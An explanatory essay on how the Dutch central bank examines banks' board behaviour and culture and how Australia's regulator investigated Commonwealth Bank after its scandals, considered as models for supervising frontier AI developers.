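# Behaviour and culture supervision of banks as a model for overseeing AI developers

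## What it means for a supervisor to assess a firm's culture

In behaviour and culture supervision, a public authority directly examines how a firm's leaders and staff decide, communicate and challenge one another. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), introduced it in 2010 for banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices, and its organisational psychologists sit in on board meetings. Australia's prudential regulator instead commissioned a public inquiry into Commonwealth Bank's culture in 2017–18, after failures there. Governments could use either approach as a model for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

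### Rules and supervision

A rule fixes in advance what a firm must do, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold. Supervision is oversight by officials who can demand non-public information from a firm and have discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces this combination to the oversight of banks. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. If the bank's own risk staff have doubts about the product, the supervisor can press for changes even if no rule forbids the product, starting with informal advice and escalating if the bank ignores it.

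A prudential supervisor, such as DNB, uses these powers to check that banks and insurers are sound enough to stay solvent. Authorities use the term "supervision" differently. The Central Bank of Ireland, in *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018), uses it more narrowly, to mean monitoring compliance with rules and standards, although its review of those banks went much further.

Wills lists several drawbacks of discretion. Firms may not know how to comply, officials may decide arbitrarily, and supervisors may drift towards serving the industry or sharing its outlook (regulatory capture), especially where the industry pays much better than the state. These problems are harder to control when supervisors assess culture, because a bank can calculate its capital ratio but has no comparable measure of whether its directors challenge the chief executive enough.

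### Governance, behaviour and culture

Governance is the formal structure of a firm: its boards, committees, reporting lines and division of duties. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* also uses the term for a firm's legal form, its internal procedures and the way managers carry out their duties, so governance overlaps with behaviour. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is an example of a governance failure. It went eight months without a chief risk officer, a gap anyone could have seen from its organisation chart. In *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, Raaijmakers, who formerly led DNB's programme, gives a behavioural explanation for the gap, attributing it to overconfidence.

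DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for other supervisors, defines behaviour as what other people can see or hear. Shouting is behaviour, while "he is angry" is an interpretation of it. In the handbook's example, DNB staff attended a board meeting where the chief executive and the finance chief whispered to each other while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with his arms folded, and another member stared at the ceiling and out of the window. The observers suspected a lack of trust, and after the meeting all the board members admitted to an atmosphere of distrust, which an organisation chart would not have revealed. Their admission matters because folded arms alone are weak evidence. DNB anonymises its cases, so outsiders cannot check them.

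DNB follows the organisational scholar Edgar Schein, who defined culture as the shared assumptions that a group learns while solving its problems and then teaches to newcomers as the correct way to think. DNB pictures this as an iceberg, with behaviour above the waterline and group dynamics and mindset (deeply held beliefs and values) below. DNB studies the group. Supervisors already vet the competence and integrity of individual directors through fit-and-proper testing, but a board of competent people can still defer to a dominant chief executive.

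Risk culture consists of the shared habits and beliefs within a firm's culture that shape how people notice, raise and act on risks to the firm. The European Central Bank (ECB) separates it from governance in much the same way as DNB. According to Grant Thornton's summary, *ECB publish draft guidance on governance and risk culture* (2024), governance covers formal policies and committees, while risk culture is less tangible and depends more on behaviour. Safety culture is the corresponding term in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and people now apply it to AI developers too.

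### Why the 2008 crisis widened supervision

DNB says that before 2008 its supervision was mostly backward-looking and focused on financial risks, systems and controls. Its staff read financial reports, checked compliance and tested the suitability of directors. The financial crisis persuaded DNB that many failed institutions had boards and committees in place, but that the way people behaved within them had caused trouble that this approach missed. DNB then added work on business models, board effectiveness, and behaviour and culture, hoping to catch problems before they affected the balance sheet.

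DNB gave three reasons for supervising behaviour and culture. Capital and liquidity requirements had not prevented the excessive risk-taking behind the crisis, and DNB expected the wave of regulation that followed to have limits too. It added that public trust, on which financial stability depends, responds to how people think banks behave. Finally, Dutch law requires banks to organise their operations soundly, and European guidelines require the people who run a bank and the people who oversee them to interact effectively. An official can confirm from documents that a board has enough independent members, but needs other evidence to find out whether those members ever stand up to the executives.

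In 2013 it became widely known that staff at several banks had manipulated Libor, an interest rate used as a reference for mortgages and many other products. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, was fined €774 million and blamed a few individual employees. DNB answered that leadership, strategy and incentives might have made the misconduct possible, in which case dismissing the culprits would not remove the cause.

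DNB's evidence linking culture to performance and conduct consists largely of correlations. It cites a 2011 survey of 55 papers, most of which supported a connection between corporate culture and company performance. It also cites a survey of 500,000 employees, in which those in high-integrity workplaces were 67% less likely to observe misconduct. Most of this research concerns companies in general. DNB accepts that a firm's success may improve its culture, as well as the reverse. The findings make culture a reasonable thing for a supervisor to look at, but they do not establish that a supervisor can improve it.

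### On site or off site, formal or informal

Authorities that took an interest in culture after 2008 used very different methods. Raaijmakers sorts these by where officials gather evidence and what they examine. Officials may gather evidence on site, or off site from reports and data. They may examine formal drivers of behaviour, such as job descriptions, reporting lines and bonus schemes, or informal ones, such as relationships, the working climate and unwritten rules. The table sorts the main methods by these two distinctions.

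| | Formal structures | Informal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Off site** | Regular reports and statistics, used to build a risk profile of the firm | Staff surveys and self-assessments |
| **On site** | Inspections of governance, responsibilities and pay | Behavioural reviews, with interviews, focus groups and observed meetings |

Staff surveys are the cheapest way to gather information about informal behaviour from large numbers of employees. The UK's Banking Standards Board, a voluntary body that banks funded through membership fees, surveyed more than 72,000 people at 26 banks and building societies in 2018, according to MinterEllison's *Little measurable improvement?* (2019). The body, by then called the Financial Services Culture Board, reported that the share of employees who agreed that senior leaders mean what they say rose from 62% in 2016 to 73% in 2022. Such figures can be compared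 between firms and over time. But they record what employees perceive and are willing to report, and many employees do not reply. In 2023, 53% of staff answered a similar survey by the Irish Banking Culture Board, according to its page on the *éist 2026 Staff Culture survey* (2026).

In a self-assessment, the supervisor asks the firm or its managers to describe their own culture, as Australia's prudential regulator has required firms to do. But DNB regards culture as a common blind spot among managers, and a board that is unaware of its own habits will leave them out of its answers.

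Behavioural reviews try to get round this by comparing what people report with what they do. The Central Bank of Ireland's 2018 review of the country's five main retail banks, carried out with DNB, used almost every method in the table. The team, which included behavioural psychologists, spent about 1,400 hours reading strategies, role profiles and staff surveys. At each bank it surveyed some 100 people, mostly managers just below the executive committee, about the committee's leadership. It then collected 75 self-assessment questionnaires, held interviews of about 90 minutes with the people who had completed them, and observed ten executive meetings. It also picked about two recent decisions per bank in which customers' interests had to be weighed against profit, and traced how the bank had reached them, without assessing whether they were appropriate.

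The reviews produced findings that do not appear in financial returns. Several executive committees were still "firefighting" years after the crisis and had little time for longer-term change. Senior managers kept sending operational questions upwards. Many banks reasoned that because they had survived the crisis, they could manage a change of culture, which the reviewers thought over-optimistic. The central bank required every bank to submit an action plan. Because the findings rest on expert judgement, the team had its members and outside specialists challenge one another's interpretations. The findings cover only the top of each bank, and the public saw them only in aggregate because Irish law limits what the central bank may disclose about a single firm.

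Raaijmakers observes that most supervisors prefer to work off site and focus on formal structures. She wants them to do more intensive reviews, arguing that reading policies and frameworks at a distance reveals almost nothing about informal behaviour. She is not neutral, as the former head of the Dutch programme, but the Irish findings support her on this point. She also concedes that it is legally undesirable to take measures against a bank solely on qualitative evidence about informal behaviour. A supervisor who has observed a docile board may therefore need more concrete evidence before taking measures against the bank.

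### Where other authorities stand in 2026

Several authorities have adopted some form of the practice, and some have since softened it. The ECB interviews bank staff and attends board meetings, which has drawn complaints that it is exceeding its mandate, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *Culture matters*. In its draft *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB called banks' progress insufficient and promised closer scrutiny. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report confined to good practices, planned for early 2027. The guidance was never binding, and replacing it does not in itself end the ECB's attendance at board meetings. The Central Bank of Ireland still stresses firms' culture in its priorities for 2026, according to Walkers' *Central Bank regulatory and supervisory outlook 2026* (2026). Canada's Office of the Superintendent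 of Financial Institutions (OSFI) replaced a draft guideline on culture and behaviour risk with a simpler *Regulatory Notice on Culture Risk Management* (2024). It removed the term "behaviour risk" after respondents called it confusing, and stated that it prescribes no particular culture. In January 2026 OSFI (2026) opened a nine-month consultation on the accountability of boards and senior leaders. The UK's conduct regulator dropped a planned review of bank culture, partly to avoid duplicating the Banking Standards Board's work, as it explained in *Culture in banking*. The Board, which was never a supervisor, closed in 2023 because it could not count on a full year's income.

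### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Wills suggests identifying them by measures such as computing power. Under his proposal, a law would forbid training above a set threshold unless the company submitted to supervision. Officials could then request test results, read internal documents and observe internal meetings, chiefly to learn what the models can do, what risks they carry and how the company uses systems it has not released. Observing meetings for that purpose differs from studying how executives treat one another. As of October 2026, there is no well-known case of a public authority examining an AI developer's culture as DNB examines a bank's. Supervisors usually keep findings about individual firms confidential, so a first examination could happen without the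 public knowing.

People disagree about whether and how officials should assess the culture of AI developers. Some would apply the methods used for banks, either early, as DNB does, or after a serious failure, as in Australia. Others prefer the methods of nuclear regulators, whose industry has long treated safety culture as a subject of its own. Still others think supervisors should leave culture entirely to the firms' boards.

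## The case for examining culture early: the Dutch central bank's method

DNB argues that a supervisor who examines a firm's culture early can press for changes before bad habits lead to losses. A board that always defers to its chief executive, for example, can go a long time before it makes an expensive mistake, and the firm's accounts may look healthy until then. VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, gives the further examples of a board split into two camps and managers who keep quiet in meetings because they feel insecure.

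DNB adds that supervisors who treat each incident separately only relieve symptoms. It describes a midsize firm with a history of compliance and integrity problems that took up a disproportionate amount of supervisors' time. A fine and a stronger position for risk management had made little difference. The firm's regular supervisors could not work out why people there behaved as they did, so they asked for behavioural specialists. "Early" is relative here, since the firm had already been fined when the specialists came in.

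DNB also says that behaviour predicts financial results to some extent. Outsiders could test this only by comparing how firms fared after good and bad assessments, but DNB keeps its findings on individual firms confidential.

### History and scale

DNB published a policy paper on ethical culture in 2009 and says it began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010. Some accounts give 2011 instead, and VoxEU counts examinations from 2010 but calls culture a key theme for DNB since 2011. DNB probably launched the programme in 2010 and began most of its fieldwork a year later. Its first themed round of examinations, on decision-making, took place in 2011, and its brochure for firms and other regulators, *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, covers about 30 investigations between May 2011 and December 2012.

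The idea met scepticism both inside and outside DNB. In the foreword to DNB's 2015 handbook, Frank Elderson, then an executive director, recalls critics asking whether the central bank was exceeding its remit and doing the work of consultants. DNB replied that it had to watch anything that might endanger financial stability, because safeguarding that stability was its mission. That answer would justify examining almost anything about a bank, and DNB also needed a narrower basis in law. Elderson reports that the scepticism gradually gave way to appreciation. A consultancy that evaluated the programme heard positive reactions from board members at nine institutions, among others, but it collected opinions and did not measure results.

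DNB hired organisational psychologists and specialists in managing change because its existing staff lacked the skills for this work. After reviewing decision-making, it examined board effectiveness in 2011–12 and behaviour and culture more generally in 2012–13. In 2014 it joined the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the other Dutch financial supervisor, in studying whether large banks and insurers could carry through major changes. The two supervisors found that people were willing to change but that priorities were unclear. Reviews of risk culture and of the root causes of persistent problems followed in 2015.

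By then DNB had completed 52 examinations. VoxEU lists 20 at banks, 16 at insurers, 10 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices, which administer companies on behalf of clients. DNB's handbook also gives a total of 52, but its table adds up to 54 because it includes one more insurer and one more pension fund. Most of the examinations concerned senior management, and more than half of the boards had serious problems with their culture. DNB selects firms by risk, so this share is weak evidence about the financial sector as a whole.

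FINSIA, an Australian professional body for finance, later reported that a DNB team of 13 had carried out about 100 assessments. The article is undated but refers to eight years of work, which suggests it was written around 2018. That is roughly a dozen assessments a year. The Netherlands has more than 300 pension funds alone, so most firms cannot have been assessed. DNB's *Behaviour and culture in the financial sector* now presents the work as part of the central bank's supervision of governance, behaviour and culture, with the same aim as before.

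### What the iceberg model adds

Examiners use the three layers of DNB's iceberg to decide what to look for. In the visible layer, behaviour, they focus on decision-making, leadership and communication. DNB judges whether decisions are balanced, meaning that the board has visibly weighed all the relevant interests and risks, and consistent, meaning that they fit the firm's stated values and goals. Examiners also check whether leaders set realistic targets and leave room to discuss mistakes and alternative views.

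Group dynamics are the relationships and tensions between members of a group. VoxEU reports that DNB's examiners found pension fund boards divided between employers' and employees' representatives. Researchers then studied 318 Dutch pension funds and found that the more the two sides differed in age and gender, the more strongly members felt the division and the less effective they thought their board was. Boards that took time to reflect on how they worked could remove much of this effect. The study gives some support to the examiners' observation, but it relied on boards' opinions of themselves, not on the funds' performance.

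Mindset is the hardest layer to examine. DNB contrasts traders, who often want excitement and quick results, with internal auditors, who tend to avoid risk. To learn about directors' beliefs, examiners ask what makes them proud of their organisation and which events shaped their careers. They also listen for recurring words. At one firm, board members often mentioned "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the members were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise each other plainly. DNB classed the politeness as a risk. Another observer might have seen it as good manners, so DNB looks for recurring patterns and does not rely on a single remark.

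### How an examination proceeds

DNB chooses which firms to examine in several ways. Its analysis of the whole sector may identify a firm where much of the board has changed or senior people have behaved badly. A firm's regular supervisors may also report a problem that they cannot explain. In themed rounds, DNB examines the same subject at several firms at once. It has mostly examined how well boards work, but it has also examined risk culture and firms' capacity for change.

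The team starts by reading documents about the firm's business model, structure, incentives and staff surveys. It also talks to the regular supervisors, partly to find out whether they get on with the firm. From this it develops a central question. Dutch firms have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board of non-executives, which oversees it. At one large institution, supervisors could not tell which board was in charge. The team decided to examine the supervisory board because it seemed to be the link between the managers and the two main shareholders.

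The team also selects one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and traces how the firm reached it. It obtains the minutes and any analysis the board used, and later asks the people involved about their part. DNB finds that a concrete case helps examiners identify the habits and beliefs behind what directors did.

Before the interviews, examiners meet the management board in person to explain what they are doing. They acknowledge that it is awkward for DNB to ask people to speak openly in a relationship the firm cannot refuse. Insiders usually hold back until they trust the examiners. Each board member also completes a self-assessment on subjects such as social skills and the ability to reflect. Some have instead sent a curriculum vitae, or a letter saying they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer. It suspects that many directors rose through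 technical ability and have little practice in assessing themselves.

Interviews are the core of the method. At banks and insurers, the examiners speak to members of both boards and to staff, using prepared questions but following up on whatever comes out. They compare a person's formal role in the chosen decision with what they actually did. They ask for stories about particular incidents, and look for contradictions between what people say and what they do. A staff survey can add the views of employees lower in the firm, for instance on whether managers follow the firm's values. The document study, surveys and interviews take about two months, according to FINSIA, and then the team attends a board meeting.

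### What observers record in the boardroom

Two examiners attend the meeting. They pay little attention to the subject under discussion and concentrate on how the members deal with it. DNB has them note how often and how long each person speaks, and what effect the comments have. They also watch posture, facial expressions and whether people listen. They note whom the chair invites to speak and who informally leads the discussion, who may not be the chair.

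A record of who speaks to whom can show differences in power and status. Observers sometimes see one side of the table debating while the other stays silent. They also look at the roles people take, since a board needs members who challenge proposals as well as members who make and support them. If nobody challenges a proposal, members may be agreeing only out of courtesy. Examiners can compare what they observe with the interviews, in which executives have sometimes criticised a colleague's plans and then admitted that they had never raised their objections with him.

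Observers also record how the board receives questions and dissent. In one meeting, a member asked about the minutes because he wanted to understand them better, and a colleague made it personal by telling him that he "should read more carefully". On some boards with specialist finance and risk committees, DNB saw the specialists answer other members' questions irritably, and those members became reluctant to ask simple but fundamental ones. On other such boards, the specialists took the time to explain, and the rest of the board could challenge them. Examiners also look at how long a member can hold a minority view before giving in to the group.

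### Do boards behave differently when watched?

Directors may well behave better with two central bank officials in the room, and DNB accepts that observing meetings is a controversial part of its method. It says the meetings nonetheless take place fairly naturally. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told the magazine *Vrij Nederland* in 2013 that he had been doubtful, but that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". DNB adds that one meeting cannot support major conclusions. It usually observes the board late in the examination, to check a view it has already formed by other means.

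Wynaendts's account is weak evidence, because a chief executive is poorly placed to notice whether colleagues are holding back, and DNB cites no comparison of observed and unobserved meetings. The use of other evidence is a better answer. Examiners usually reconstruct from documents a decision that the board took before they arrived, so their presence cannot have affected it. Observing meetings late has a drawback, though, because examiners who have already formed a view may see what they expect to see.

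Boards probably behave better when they are being watched, so a smooth meeting proves little and bad behaviour in front of examiners is more telling. In one case, a chief executive and finance chief whispered while their chairman was speaking, even though DNB's observers were in the room.

### From observations to a judgement

One case from DNB's handbook shows how examiners combine their evidence. A small financial firm within a larger group had been making serious losses. Its investment strategy banned a certain class of shares because they had lost money before. The board still approved a proposal that included them, probably in the hope of raising income, and the firm lost a substantial part of its capital.

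DNB found faults in both procedure and behaviour. The board had not involved its risk and compliance officers early enough, and the risk analysis left out several major risks. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. People throughout the firm were too optimistic. They had not analysed the previous year's disastrous results, and probably assumed that the parent company would rescue them. In the iceberg model, the chief executive's conduct was the visible behaviour, the lack of resistance was part of the group dynamics, and the optimism was part of the mindset. The written strategy contained a sensible ban on risky shares, so a supervisor who checked only that document would have missed these problems.

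The case illustrates what examiners look for, but it is less useful as evidence that they can find it early. DNB describes the decision already knowing about the loss, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer. Other boards may have deferred to their chief executives in the same way and made money.

Each examiner first sorts their own findings and looks for behaviour that recurs. The team then compares findings and accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Colleagues who took no part in the examination, including supervisors from the AFM, question the findings. DNB wants this challenge because it expects examiners' professional and personal backgrounds to affect what they see. Agreement between methods is a useful check, but weaker than it may seem, because self-assessments, interviews and surveys all collect what people say about their firm, and the same team interprets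 the answers.

Finally, the team places the firm in one of three categories, and colleagues challenge that decision as well.

| Category | Situation | DNB's response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The board does not recognise its risky behaviour, and change is urgent | Confront the board, set clear limits and take formal action to secure quick changes |
| Orange | There are serious risks, but they have usually not yet caused major financial problems | Question the board's assumptions and explain what has to change |
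| Green | The firm's behaviour and culture raise no concerns | Confirm the strengths and keep up the dialogue |

### Feedback and follow-up

DNB presents its findings to the board in what it calls a challenging dialogue. It prefers conversation to letters and reports because it believes people change when they feel a problem, not just when they read an analysis of it. The board can defend its approach or accept that it needs to change. DNB describes one top management team that delivered messages well but didn't listen well to replies. The managers rejected this criticism at first, but a few weeks later they admitted the problem in front of a larger group of staff and asked for help.

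DNB takes such admissions as a sign that it has found the real issues, but they are weaker evidence than it assumes, because a firm has good reason to agree with an authority it depends on. If a board disagrees, DNB may attribute this to a blind spot or to resistance, and it defines the red category by a failure to recognise risky behaviour. Directors who think the examiners are wrong could therefore have trouble convincing them.

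The firm has to decide how to change, and DNB monitors whether it does. DNB suggests, for example, that boards appoint a devil's advocate to argue against proposals and rotate the role so that no one becomes the permanent critic. It also wants boards to define a problem and compare alternatives before they choose a solution. After examinations, some firms have changed the membership of their boards or given risk and compliance staff a stronger role in decisions. Others have revised their strategy or hired coaches. DNB concludes that decisions improved in most cases. It reviewed this claim in 2023, and academics have examined it through interviews.

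### Legal basis and what happens when a board refuses

Article 3:17 of the Financial Supervision Act requires Dutch banks to organise their operations soundly. In DNB's handbook, one of its lawyers explains that this duty extends to the boardroom because sound operations depend on good governance, which depends on how directors behave as well as on how the firm has organised its board. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which sets common EU standards for bank supervision, expect those who oversee a bank to be ready and able to challenge those who run it. DNB reasons that it needs psychological methods to find out whether they are. Similar rules cover insurers and pension funds. DNB's reasoning is plausible, but it is its own interpretation of a broad duty.

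If a board resists, DNB can take its concerns to the supervisory board and put more pressure on the firm. In severe cases it can replace executives, but only as a last resort, partly because new people may fall into the same habits if nothing else changes. Some board members have lost their positions after examinations. Enforcement followed where behaviour had led a firm to break the rules, according to FINSIA.

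DNB has the least evidence when it examines a board early. A board with bad habits may not yet have broken any rule or lost any money, so DNB has only qualitative evidence of the kind Raaijmakers would not base measures on. DNB calls the orange category the most complex, because the harm is less visible and the board may not believe there is a problem. In these cases DNB relies largely on persuasion, although the board knows that stronger measures are possible.

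### No prescribed culture

Firms often ask DNB to describe the culture it wants, but DNB declines. It thinks a firm's own leaders and staff know the firm best, and that a supervisor who prescribed a culture would in effect be running the firm. It also believes there is no single best way to lead. A chief executive who needs new ideas and support should involve others in a decision, but in a crisis it may be better to give orders.

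DNB sets minimum requirements for how boards make decisions. It considers groupthink dangerous in any firm because the wish to agree makes a group overlook risks. Some of its other standards are quite detailed. Its list of bad practices includes a board whose members always sit in the same places and speak in the same order, so that the last to speak may have little to add. DNB also criticises minutes that record every word and minutes too brief to show the board's reasons. A director could fairly object that such standards amount to a model of a good board. But they concern how people reach decisions, not what they decide, so a supervisor could at least try them on an AI developer, where there is no agreed safe practice to check against.

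DNB examines much less than the whole of a firm's culture. It concentrates on boards and senior managers because it believes that staff copy their leaders. At one firm, a top manager held meetings to encourage staff to ask questions, then called the first question stupid. Employees were still telling the story years later. However, examiners cannot learn what is happening in a branch or a sales team by studying the firm's leaders. FINSIA points out that much of the sales misconduct exposed by Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry into banking, took place far below executive level. Wijnand Nuijts, who led DNB's team, accepts that the team can influence the rest of a firm only indirectly.

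## The case for inquiry after failure: Australia and Commonwealth Bank

When DNB examines a board that has not yet broken any rules, it relies largely on persuasion. The opposing view is that a firm changes more after a failure, if a regulator investigates it in public and makes it bear a cost until it has fixed its faults. The main example is the inquiry that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) set up in 2017 into Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution.

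APRA had already tried advising the bank privately. In December 2015 it reviewed how the bank managed operational risk, the risk of loss from faulty processes, systems or people. It concluded that the bank was not effectively finding and fixing its significant risks. The bank admitted several specific faults but rejected the general conclusion. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) reported in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* that some issues from that review were still open more than two years later. In May 2018 APRA published their report, which made similar but much broader criticisms, and required the bank to hold extra capital. The bank accepted all 35 of the report's recommendations the same day. In the media release *CBA to implement all recommendations of APRA’s Prudential Inquiry* (Commonwealth Bank, 2018), chief executive Matt Comyn called the report "critical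 but fair" and apologised to customers, staff, regulators and shareholders.

Publicity may not be the only reason for the difference, because the bank had changed its chair and chief executive in between. APRA's private advice had led to individual repairs, although it did not persuade the bank that it had a general problem. After the 2015 review, the board began to receive regular reports on overdue problems, and one person told Laker and colleagues that APRA's letters were "ammunition" and that managers could not have obtained money for repairs without them.

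### What prompted the inquiry

Commonwealth Bank had had a series of scandals since 2008. It had mis-sold loans that customers used to invest in products recommended by another firm, Storm Financial. Some of its financial advisers had committed misconduct, and it had charged customers for advice they never received. CommInsure, its insurance subsidiary, had used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its policies. In 2017 AUSTRAC, the government agency that polices money laundering, sued the bank over breaches of the money-laundering rules. APRA announced its inquiry on 28 August 2017, after those allegations, according to InvestorDaily's *‘Reactive and complacent’ CBA enters EU* (2018).

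In its announcement, APRA called Commonwealth Bank well capitalised and financially sound, but argued that the long-run health of the financial system also depends on public confidence that banks are well governed. DNB had justified its own programme partly on the same grounds.

### The panel and its evidence

On 8 September 2017 APRA appointed a panel of John Laker, chairman of the Banking and Finance Oath; Jillian Broadbent, a company director; and Graeme Samuel, a professor at Monash Business School. The panel began investigating in October, gave APRA a progress report on 31 January 2018 and delivered its final report on 30 April. The bank had to pay the costs.

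In the terms of reference, APRA asked the panel to examine how the bank's governance, culture and accountability had contributed to the scandals, and to recommend changes. It wanted the panel to consider, at a minimum, whether the bank's structure, financial targets and pay conflicted with sound risk management. The panel had no power to rule on court cases, other regulators' actions or individual customers' complaints.

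Laker and colleagues had little more than six months, so they narrowed the work further. They concentrated on the previous five years and on non-financial risk, which covers misconduct, compliance failures and faulty operations. They examined only the parts of the group that APRA supervised, which excluded financial advice, the source of two of the scandals. They defined culture, much as other supervisors define risk culture, as the norms of behaviour that determine whether people can identify, openly discuss, escalate and act on risks.

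The panel's staff came from APRA and Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy that supplied comparisons with banks abroad. They read the papers and minutes of the board, its committees and the executive committee, as well as risk policies and reports by internal auditors and outside reviewers. They interviewed directors and employees at different levels, surveyed staff and held focus groups. The panel also met APRA, AUSTRAC, the financial ombudsman and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat customers.

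The bank's own papers are the strongest part of this evidence. Auditors had written many of them years before the inquiry, so hindsight could not have affected their content, although it may have affected which ones the panel cited. The panel had outside members but was not fully independent of APRA. APRA's staff did much of the fieldwork, and the terms of reference covered the bank's conduct but not APRA's supervision of it. The panel's finding that the bank responded to regulators in a slow and legalistic way rested partly on the regulators' own accounts.

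### Success and complacency

The panel's central conclusion was that "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". The bank ranked first on many financial measures, and its people took this as proof that it was well run and cautious. One interviewee said staff assumed controls were working because losses had been low. But in December 2017, the bank itself rated almost 12% of the key controls over its most serious risks as marginal or unsatisfactory, above its own 10% warning level.

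Commonwealth Bank had led the major Australian banks in a customer satisfaction survey since July 2015. Its board saw those scores but received no figures on complaints. In one 12-month period the bank logged 885,849 complaints and checked only 3.4% of them for wider problems. Those checks found about 250 potential issues. Laker and colleagues argued that a good average score could hide the customers whom the bank had treated very badly.

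The panel also thought the bank was reactive, dealing with risks only after they had caused trouble, and insular, learning little from its own mistakes or other people's. The bank was also collegial, with employees trusting one another and excusing poor results by pointing to good intentions. Many of DNB's examples involve distrust or a domineering chief executive, but trust had a similar effect at Commonwealth Bank because it made senior executives reluctant to raise concerns about each other's departments. The panel accepted that trust and good intentions are part of a sound culture. A supervisor therefore has to find out what a trait leads people to do, rather than simply classify it as good or bad.

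### A board that did not press

The board's audit committee oversaw the bank's internal auditors, who rated their most serious reports red. The auditors issued red reports on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the 2015 report, they wrote that one issue had not progressed since 2013 because nobody took responsibility for the processes involved. By September 2016 they were reporting that many earlier problems remained unresolved and that some had returned because the fixes were inadequate.

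The committee's members did not routinely see these reports. Members other than the chair rarely asked for them and relied on a summary from the auditors. The managers responsible for a fault did not normally have to appear before the committee, and nobody regularly told it which repairs were overdue. The committee described its approach as a "light hand on the tiller". Directors and senior managers nevertheless told Laker and colleagues that the bank's governance was very effective, and some called the committee "world class".

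A separate risk committee was supposed to judge how much risk the bank was running, and it shared members with the audit committee so that information would pass between them. But when the audit committee discussed the second red report in August 2015, it did not formally ask the risk committee to reconsider the danger from money laundering. The risk committee's papers did not reflect how serious the problem was until November 2016, when the bank's risk staff rated money laundering the top operational risk. Risk committee members who were not on the audit committee could not recall receiving the red reports.

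The panel also found the kind of problem that DNB's observers look for. The former chair of the risk committee and the former chief risk officer were respected experts who worked closely together. Others at the committee's meetings came to think that the real meeting had already taken place, which discouraged them from challenging what they heard. The two were strongest on financial risk and knew less about operations and compliance.

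### Unclear accountability

Below the board, an executive committee brought together the heads of the main business units and support functions. Its charter made it advisory, and the former chief executive gave each head wide freedom to run their own unit. No one was clearly responsible for risks that crossed several units.

The bank's sale of credit card insurance illustrates the result. The policy could repay a customer's debt after a job loss, but customers who were already unemployed were unlikely to be able to claim this benefit. Internal reviewers warned in 2013 about how the bank designed and sold such insurance. In April 2015 auditors found that it had sold the policy to about 64,000 people who were unemployed when they applied for a card. Branch and telephone staff then began asking customers whether they had a job, but the bank only added a warning to the small print on its website.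 The audit committee heard in February 2016 that the matter was closed. In August 2017 ASIC announced that the bank would refund 65,000 customers more than A$10 million, and in March 2018 the bank said it would stop selling the product.

The bank unit that issued the insurance and the one that distributed it strongly disagreed about what to do. The executive committee had no authority to decide between them and was reluctant to force an agreement. Laker and colleagues concluded that the bank had asked "can we?" and neglected "should we?". They reached the same conclusion about CommInsure, which had known since 2012 that medical definitions of a heart attack were changing. In 2014, when many competitors had updated their definitions, CommInsure only renamed its benefit "heart attack of specified severity".

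Responsibility was also unclear between business managers and risk staff. Many banks use the three lines of defence model, in which business managers are responsible for the risks they create, risk and compliance staff check and challenge them, and auditors check that the whole system works. Commonwealth Bank had tried several times to introduce this model, but in some units risk staff were still doing the managers' work, such as verifying home loan files, and had less time to challenge the managers. By late 2017 the chief risk officer had a backlog of 27 projects that the bank considered worthwhile but had not funded or carried out. The list named a senior member of the risk staff for each project, but no business managers.

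### Known problems that stayed open

Employees did report problems. The former chief executive had encouraged them to speak up, and the number of issues recorded rose by 24% in 2016. But the bank was poor at resolving them. Over three years, the time it took to close a serious issue rose from 200 to 275 days. In December 2014 auditors checked five money-laundering issues and found that managers had closed four of them without fully dealing with the risk.

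In one case that Laker and colleagues traced, managers learned of weak controls in December 2011 but did nothing until APRA required action a year later. They started a project in May 2013 and ended it in January 2015, although auditors had said there was not enough evidence to close some of the issues. A red audit report led the bank to restart the work in October 2015, and the bank did not confirm that it had finished until March 2018. Audit committee minutes showed that managers often knew about other weaknesses but acted only after auditors or a regulator raised them.

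The way the bank allocated money encouraged delay. It almost always approved repairs for problems rated high risk, but it set nothing aside for those rated medium, so those problems tended to go unrepaired until they got worse. Finance staff questioned proposals closely on cost, and for compliance projects they sometimes asked whether the problem had ever led to fines.

The panel found that, until AUSTRAC took legal action, poor results for risk or customers had little effect on senior managers' pay. The bank also tolerated late projects and overdue audit issues, with few consequences for those responsible. In August 2017, the month APRA announced the inquiry, the bank's board cut the top executives' short-term bonuses for the year to zero. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA receives APRA endorsement for plan to address recommendations of Prudential Inquiry* later put the total cost to current and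 former executives at more than A$60 million.

### How much of this was culture?

Laker and colleagues considered cultural factors central to the bank's failings, but much of their evidence concerns governance. The executive committee had no power to withdraw the credit card insurance, and the audit committee did not receive full reports. A sceptic could say that the bank needed better committees and that talk of complacency adds nothing to the explanation.

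Culture helps to explain why capable people at Commonwealth Bank put up with arrangements they could have changed. People at the bank had known about many of the gaps for years, and the directors could have asked for the audit reports at any time, though most did not. But the panel studied a single bank after it had failed, and remarked that many of the bank's core problems were common across the industry. If more successful banks were just as complacent, complacency alone cannot explain why this one got into trouble.

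### How APRA enforced the recommendations

Most of the panel's recommendations on governance were concrete. It wanted the audit committee to deal directly with the managers responsible for serious faults, and the board to see complaints data. It also called for a new executive committee on non-financial risk and a more senior head of compliance. Other recommendations were harder to verify, such as asking senior executives to accept collective responsibility for the whole bank and challenge one another constructively.

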